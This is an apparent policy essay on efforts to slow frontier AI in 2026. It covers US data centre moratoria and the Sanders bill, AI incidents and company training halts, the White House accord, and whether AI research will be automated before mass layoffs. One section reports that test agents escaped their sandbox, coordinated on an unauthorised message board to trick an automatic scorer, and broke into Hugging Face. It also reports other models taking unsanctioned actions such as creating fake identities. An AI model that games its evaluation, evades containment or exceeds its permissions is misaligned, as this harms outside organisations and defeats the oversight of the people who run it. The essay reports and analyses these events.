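The bill would also prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, a step Leicht had expected Congress to overlook when halting construction at home. Probably no country meets all the bill's conditions today, so the export ban would at first cut American chip companies off from nearly every foreign AI customer. Huawei and other Chinese chip makers could still supply their own market.

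Both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In July, few members of Congress supported a moratorium, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). Two weeks after the election, a group of House Democrats and members-elect gathered outside the Capitol to demand a vote for one (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup*, Times Republican, 2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium.

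Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 16% of 393 winners of congressional races supported a ban or moratorium on data centres at some level of government, while 62% preferred regulation. At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have backed a ban that applies only to public land, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Any national moratorium would also need the signature of President Trump, who has said that communities should oppose data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor".

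### What the states have done

Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first state moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She did so because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill and needed the jobs, according to AP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026).

New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium on data centres on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt to permits for those that use 50 megawatts or more. The halt ends when the state finishes new environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a bill covering data centres above 20 megawatts, but Hochul had not signed it. In October, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked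 the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes this as a de facto moratorium. The same month, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium.

Texas matters more than any of these because developers plan to build so much there. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had spent years attracting the industry, paused new grid connections for large users on 3 August and environmental permits for data centres on 21 September, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). He still lost the election. Regulators resumed work on permits on 17 November, but the pause on grid connections continues.

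Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents. She can probably impose it alone, but she will need the support of the Republican-controlled state senate to end the industry's tax breaks, as Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) explains. The governors-elect of Ohio, Georgia and Wisconsin also promised pauses, with various conditions.

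Counts of restrictions can overstate the movement's success. In June, the Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism* cited the US Data Center Moratorium Tracker as showing that 19 states had restrictions or were considering them. No state had yet imposed a moratorium. TechRadar's *Americans are increasingly opposing data centers* used the same tracker and reported proposals to pause construction in at least 18 states, of which those in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin had failed.

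Local totals have the same problem. According to Bisnow, some towns, such as Mansfield in Massachusetts, banned data centres when nobody had proposed building one there.

### How much computing power the pauses affect

The nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity, or 41% of the national total, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). More than half of that capacity is in Texas.

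Pauses will stop far less capacity than the announced totals suggest, because developers never build many of the projects they announce and pauses mostly spare those already approved. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that developers will complete only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027–2030. Only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects developers to complete still needs approval.

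Rystad estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity. If the pauses lasted another year, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, or 4% less. At the pace Rystad expects for 2029 and 2030, developers would add that 7-gigawatt difference in about three and a half months. Slow construction delays far more capacity than the pauses do, pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

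Local bans have had even less effect. More than 300 of them have delayed just three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Lacalle writes that local opposition blocked or delayed $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, but that figure isn't limited to formal bans. In July, protests and lawsuits led the developer QTS to abandon a 2,100-acre site near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, S&P Global (2026) reports.

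A company that loses one site can often find another. The operator Digital Realty said New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. According to the AI Now Institute, developers moved one unpopular project from Memphis to just across the state line. The Texas pause on grid connections did not apply to El Paso, which is on a different grid, or to projects that generate all their own power. A national moratorium would remove these options within the United States. Companies could still build abroad, but the Sanders bill would bar them from taking American chips to countries without similar laws.

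A construction halt would also take years to affect training. Building a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States takes around 24 months, according to Lacalle, and Latitude Media's *Up to half of the worlds data centers may be delayed* puts the wait between permits and power at more than a year for a large site. If a state stopped issuing permits in January 2027, companies would start to run short of capacity in 2028 or 2029, and the first models trained with less compute would appear after that. Meanwhile, companies could finish the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide. All the AI chips that Epoch AI had counted by early 2026 would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, so even if only part of the new capacity is for AI, frontier developers could keep expanding for some time.

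### What a construction halt leaves free

A data centre moratorium slows the growth of total compute but doesn't restrict research. A ban on large training runs immediately stops the next big model, but it could create a compute overhang because companies can keep building data centres.

| Activity | State or local permit pause | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Ban on large training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
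| Starting a new data centre | Stops in the area covered | Stops | Continues |
| Finishing one under construction | Mostly continues | Stops | Continues |
| Putting newer chips in an existing one | Mostly continues | Probably stops | Continues |
| Large training runs on installed chips | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Small experiments and work on better methods | Continue | Continue | Continue |

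The Sanders bill would therefore affect frontier developers much sooner than a permit pause would, because they are counting on the data centres now under construction. But even the laws needed to lift its moratorium would apply to AI products before release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. The bill would work best if it restricted data centre construction alongside a separate limit on training.

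### Whether anger about bills could become a demand to stop frontier AI

Some politicians have already linked opposition to data centres with limits on AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", and by September Sanders had moved on to the bill with Casar that would pause advanced AI itself. Representative Ansari's call for a pause after the midterms also demanded a ban on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers*. Hawley, who wants a moratorium, also opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

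Voters' opposition to data centres may go beyond complaints about bills. An ABC News poll found that 72% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the country. If most opponents just wanted them built elsewhere, the second figure should be much lower. Data centres are also the most visible part of the AI industry, so someone who dislikes AI for any reason can vote against one.

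The best counterargument is that companies can resolve complaints about bills by paying the costs themselves. Two days after the midterms, OpenAI promised to cover the full cost of electricity and infrastructure for its projects and to publish their water use (Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as 'compute campuses,' unveils new framework*). Virginia will require large users to sign 14-year contracts and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Most of the winning candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. Labour unions have also opposed state moratoria, which is evidence against the hope that workers will lead a movement against frontier AI.

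Opponents of data centres seldom raise superintelligence first. UnHerd (2026) mocked one list of objections for putting the danger of AI escaping human control last. Focusing on the buildings may suit the industry. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* argues that companies would rather fight over how fast they build than over the larger effects of their technology.

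Anger about electricity bills probably won't become a demand to stop frontier AI without another trigger. In the summer of 2026 Denning, a Bloomberg columnist, saw the debate shift from data centres to AI itself, but he linked this to models escaping their test environments and hacking other systems, not to electricity prices. The data centre campaigns still help anyone who wants a pause, because they have organised voters and shown politicians that opposing the industry can be politically safe.

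The best test of whether electricity bills are the main objection to data centres will come in places where companies already pay their full costs. Large technology companies signed a White House pledge in May to cover the costs of new data centres, yet opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose between spring and summer. The pledge was not legally binding, so voters had good reason to ignore it. If opposition stays just as high under binding rules, bills were not the main objection.

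## What the AI incidents of 2026 led companies and governments to do

In the summer of 2026, after their models got into other organisations' computers without permission, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for a few weeks. The accidents also started an argument about the speed of AI development, and by September that argument had reached the White House and Beijing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

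Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests used AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, which should have had no internet access. To cheat on the test, some of the agents escaped the test environment, broke into Hugging Face and gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release, which was running with weaker safeguards than its public models have.

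Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI then let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

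The Hugging Face attack is better described as a warning shot, since nobody was hurt and nobody disputes that AI did it. OpenAI itself used the term, and Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. It was not the treacherous turn that Bostrom described, because the agents were trying to get a test score and weren't waiting for a chance to take control.

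The remaining condition for a warning shot is that people doubt the developer can simply fix the fault, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's account includes mistakes that any careful company could correct. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how serious that activity was. OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating, which is much harder to correct. The outside investigators can't say whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs would work, because their agreement with the company didn't cover that question.

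Other companies soon reported incidents too, which made it difficult to blame the problem on one company's carelessness. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, including attempts to create fake identities online, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Meta also reported an escape.

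### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Both companies' halts mainly affected reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. On 18 August, OpenAI described its halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

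| Company | What it halted | How long the halt lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on unreleased models in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
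| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August |

Both companies paused parts of the training process, but not frontier development as a whole. Neither announced a halt to pre-training, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs throughout. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best model, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

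Besides the break-in, OpenAI had early test evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls. Outsiders can't tell whether either the break-in or the test evidence would have been enough on its own.

Anthropic's halt is more surprising, because in February it had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said then that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors advanced quickly, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports. In August Anthropic stopped some training anyway, but only to give engineers time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training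 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company can stop for a few weeks to do that and still compete, especially when its main rival has just done the same.

In April, before any of these accidents, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month after finding that it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty, and also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. The public did not hear about this ordinary quality problem at the time, but it delayed work for about as long as the accidents did.

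The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than its two-week halt did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, and that added cost will continue for as long as the monitoring stays on.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's halt. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing should mean taking as long as necessary to meet a reasonable safety standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was less satisfied. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he said the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection is strong because the companies chose when to stop and when they had done enough to restart, and competitors had no way to check either.

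### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. It asked for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call on anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

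The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%), with percentages based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI signed. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what most employees think, though support among senior researchers was far higher than these percentages suggest.

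The letter was an unusual insiders' warning because management agreed with it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei, like Paul Berg in 1974, had the power to stop the work himself, but the letter he signed argues that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

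The letter concerns the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research, which Anthropic had warned about in June when it called for a coordinated way to pause. It doesn't mention the break-in, though the break-in probably did more to draw attention to it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the letter a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026) and cited the escaped models as a reason for mandatory rules. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to agree, without waiting for governments, on a pacing plan that outsiders could verify.

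Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with the training halts. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who works at OpenAI, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" This is doubtful for OpenAI, since Altman had already said by 29 July that the break-in had forced the company to pause training. Anthropic also begins its account of its halt with the incidents. The letter may still have made it easier for both companies to announce their halts with pride.

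Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter far too soft. He pointed out that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded one. Both are probably right. A demand for a halt would have lost many of the signatories who made the letter newsworthy, but politicians could grant the softer request without stopping any AI development.

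The industry was divided even on this. Four days earlier, Microsoft had led a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia and Amazon were among its 235 corporate signatories, and OpenAI joined later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Open-weight models would make pacing harder, because a developer who disliked the limits could keep improving a downloaded model in secret.

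### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September and publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race to be first.

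Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company can't dismiss the person who runs its alignment research as disgruntled as easily as it can a departing employee.

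Members of Congress responded within days. According to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up"; Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, discussed a bill on catastrophic risks; and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI.

On 12 September, five days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had probably begun the essay before Coxon resigned, because Anthropic had promised on 31 August to say more about pacing in the coming weeks. The resignation may have affected when the essay came out, and it certainly meant that more people were paying attention.

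Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the break-in. He argued that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause catastrophic damage, and worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

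He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

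For the last step, he described possible agreements from easiest to hardest, which the Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI* summarises. Countries could begin by banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release, and after that to limit the speed at which AI systems improve themselves. The hardest agreement would be a "full pacing, or even 'pause'".

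Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms, but stressed that this did not mean stopping. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also supported more controlled development, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. After years of racing each other, these executives now publicly agreed that they were moving too fast. If Russell was right that the heads of AI companies were waiting for an accident before they would accept regulation, a fairly small one was enough to change their public statements.

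Critics doubted their motives. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise the proposals when they get in its way. Its abandoned pledge from February supports that prediction.

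Karpf also has a more practical objection. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to and regulators can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the second step because it would let a handful of American companies write the rules for everyone else under an exemption from competition law.

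At the end of September Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", a step Karpf had said Amodei would not take. OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Anthropic went ahead with its own listing plans and warned investors, in a leaked prospectus, that its technology might pose existential risks. The warnings may be sincere, but these decisions suggest that even executives who are frightened of their technology will keep raising money to build it, and that a slowdown they control will last only while they can afford it.

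### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Speaking at his golf resort in Ireland, he said some "guardrails" were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen. He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He later wrote on Truth Social that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice President JD Vance was milder and acknowledged that AI carried risks (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*).

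Trump had a point about the government's existing powers, because his administration had used some of them that summer. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The federal government can therefore keep a frontier model off the market without a new law. But these restrictions limited who could use finished models and left companies free to train better ones, whereas a pause would stop the training and leave finished models available. Officials acted because of what the models could do, and imposed most of the restrictions before anyone knew about the break-in.

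The Chinese government rejected Amodei's request for cooperation on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and had urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He may have needed to write this to get American politicians who worry about China to listen, but it gave Chinese officials an easy reason to treat his request as an attempt to hold their country back.

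Neither government denied that AI was dangerous. A senior Chinese security official had published an essay on the risks of foreign AI on the same day as Amodei's, and the White House later moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the accident had happened at an American company and gave China no new reason to trust American intentions. This supports the earlier concern that an accident in one country may not persuade another to stop.

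In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident, and evidently did not consider an attack by hundreds of AI agents on a real company to be one.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed a short agreement with six companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The agreement's title uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and does not refer to systems that far exceed human ability.

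The accord asks each company that trains frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
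- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The clause about hacking clearly reflects the summer's accidents. Outside evaluators were the first step in Amodei's essay, and 17 days later the president signed an accord that included them. Amodei still called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

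The accord has no means of enforcement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. *US AI accord* (Kumari) adds that it names no common auditor or standard testing method. A company could therefore pick a lenient evaluator and ignore an unwelcome report without breaking any law. The text does mention that it may make sense to turn the checks into law over time.

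On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. An internal team, the accord's second layer, is of little use if managers can overrule it. The board committee might help if its members are willing to confront the chief executive.

None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI, which is a larger gap for anyone who wants development to slow down. A company with excellent controls could satisfy the whole accord while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. Better checks may slow development somewhat, as OpenAI's monitoring costs suggest, but only as a side effect.

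### Why the alarm led to pacing instead of a pause

In November, Amodei called for a stronger law that, unlike the accord, would bind companies that did not want to take part. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines five elements of such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would need an agreed measure of progress, and in early December OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating how to measure capability.

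In the same essay, Amodei rejected a pause not only because he worried about authoritarian states, but also because he expected the technology to bring great benefits and believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever lost that belief. In September, he had argued that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

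People who want a full stop can reply that Amodei has mixed two arguments. China's refusal is a reason to think a pause is infeasible, but it doesn't make a pause undesirable if both countries would be safer with one. To argue that a pause is undesirable, he has to claim that companies can build powerful AI safely, and the head of alignment science at his own company says it has no plan yet for doing so with superintelligence. Amodei would presumably answer that researchers will find a plan by studying stronger models at a careful pace, but nobody can test that until those models exist.

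The events of 2026 also bear on Hall's warning that politicians in a crisis take whatever policy is most readily available. When people became alarmed, the companies had a detailed plan for outside checks and slower development. Sanders was drafting a bill that included a real halt, but his allies controlled neither Congress nor the White House. The accident did not change who held power, and those in power did not want a pause. The government adopted the part of the companies' plan that required the least of it.

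Cappelen and colleagues could fairly reply that this accident was small, and that they gave small accidents at most a slight chance of leading to a ban. It still led to partial training halts within weeks, which layoffs have not done. The accident mainly harmed a website, so it is impossible to know from this case whether one that killed people would have pushed Trump further. The insiders have not yet refused in large numbers to work on a new model. Coxon urged researchers to "call for different conditions", but so far they have signed letters or left one at a time, and a company can replace a single researcher.

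## Whether AI research is automated before mass job losses arrive

A pause triggered by mass unemployment helps only if the unemployment comes early enough. If AI companies automate their own research first, then by the time layoffs have angered voters and Congress has acted, models might be improving several times faster than before, and few people might understand how. If the layoffs come first, a government could stop development while people still direct the research and can check it.

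"Automating research" can mean that AI writes the code researchers ask for, that it speeds up research people still direct, or that it does all the research by itself. Only the last would be recursive self-improvement, and no company had reached it by December 2026. Evidence about code doesn't settle whether AI can fully automate research, though people often cite it as if it did.

### How much time full automation would leave

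Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how progress might speed up once AI does all the research. Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

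dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller.

In past data from three areas of AI research, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

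These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for λ divided by β includes values below 1, which would mean progress slows down. The data also come from years when companies were buying much more compute, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. The equation also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments. But most such estimates exclude gains from post-training, and including them would raise the result.

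If the central estimate is about right, a government would have more than a few weeks to act after full automation, but perhaps less time than Congress takes to pass a contested law.

### Why research might come first

An AI company can adopt its own models more easily than any other customer can. It can use a new model for its research almost as soon as the model is trained, without a sales team, a contract or a regulator's approval. Chan and colleagues add that AI research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success, and that the companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Whoever automates AI research first also gains a large advantage over competitors.

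Reinforcement learning requires a clear measure of whether each attempt succeeded. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs or a training method works better on a small model. Nobody can check a divorce lawyer's advice that quickly, and the effects of a new drug can take years to appear.

Companies may also keep their best research models to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about release, half expected companies to use such models only internally, while a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a release would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of compute,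 and one of them guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The interviewees came from a pool of 182 people invited, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

In 2026, Anthropic sped up its own AI development with unreleased models that it finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other companies can't use unreleased models to replace workers, such as an insurer's claims staff.

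Most employers adopt technology slowly even when they can buy it. The economist Michael Webb told the 80,000 Hours podcast, when GPT-4 was new, that the automatic telephone exchange was invented in 1892 but the number of human operators in America peaked only in 1920. The last manual operator worked until about 1980. AT&T had a monopoly and was free to automate, but replacing the equipment in a village with one operator saved very little money. Electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users.

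AI should spread faster, because a company that already has computers doesn't need new wiring to use it. But Webb's other causes of delay still apply. Doctors and lawyers have powerful professional bodies that help decide who may do their work, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in regulated professions like these. Schools and hospitals also have to reorganise around a new tool, and their staff may not want to.

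Unreliability is another obstacle to replacing workers with AI. In November 2026, researchers gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own organisation. None met the standard the researchers expect of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A payroll department can't tolerate frequent failures, but an AI laboratory can, because it can run an agent ten times and keep the attempt that passes the tests.

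Adoption may not produce visible layoffs either. Webb points out that the average McDonald's employee leaves after about six months, so a fully automated McDonald's could stop hiring and would have almost no staff within a year. The recent shortfall in white-collar hiring fits this pattern. Automation can even create jobs in the occupation it affects. Cash machines reduced the number of staff in each bank branch, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and total branch employment rose.

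### Why jobs might go first

Much office work, such as answering routine complaints or reconciling invoices, takes less skill than AI research and doesn't require inventing anything. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea before it works. If so, people could still be directing AI laboratories long after companies have replaced their invoice clerks.

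This argument is strongest against full automation. A lab where people choose the questions and AI does everything else could still move very fast, and Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

AI research also needs chips for experiments, while automated clerical work needs them only to run the AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) a day. A researcher's working day corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens, so OpenAI could in principle run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once its models were good enough. But all 20 million would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

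Nobody knows how severe the shortage would be. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause runaway progress if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Either way, the shortage has more effect on how much progress speeds up than on when AI can do the research. Office workers could lose their jobs after that date and still have time to demand a pause, because progress would have sped up only a little.

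Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic version of the argument. They think most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and much less from research and development. They also think fully automating research will require so many different abilities that AI will by then be able to do a large share of other jobs. On this view, people would see AI change the economy before they saw an explosion in research.

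Ten of the 25 researchers interviewed mentioned financial pressure to release models, and a startup founder said that laboratories must show growing revenue because they need to raise another $20 billion every year. This pressure is a good reason to expect companies to sell capable models.

AI may be worth more in other industries than in research, but that is a weak reason to expect mass layoffs before AI research is automated. A company can rent a model to insurers and also use it for its own research, so it doesn't have to choose between the two. A laboratory could automate research early because doing so is valuable to the laboratory, even if other uses of AI are worth more overall. AI can also earn money in other industries without replacing workers.

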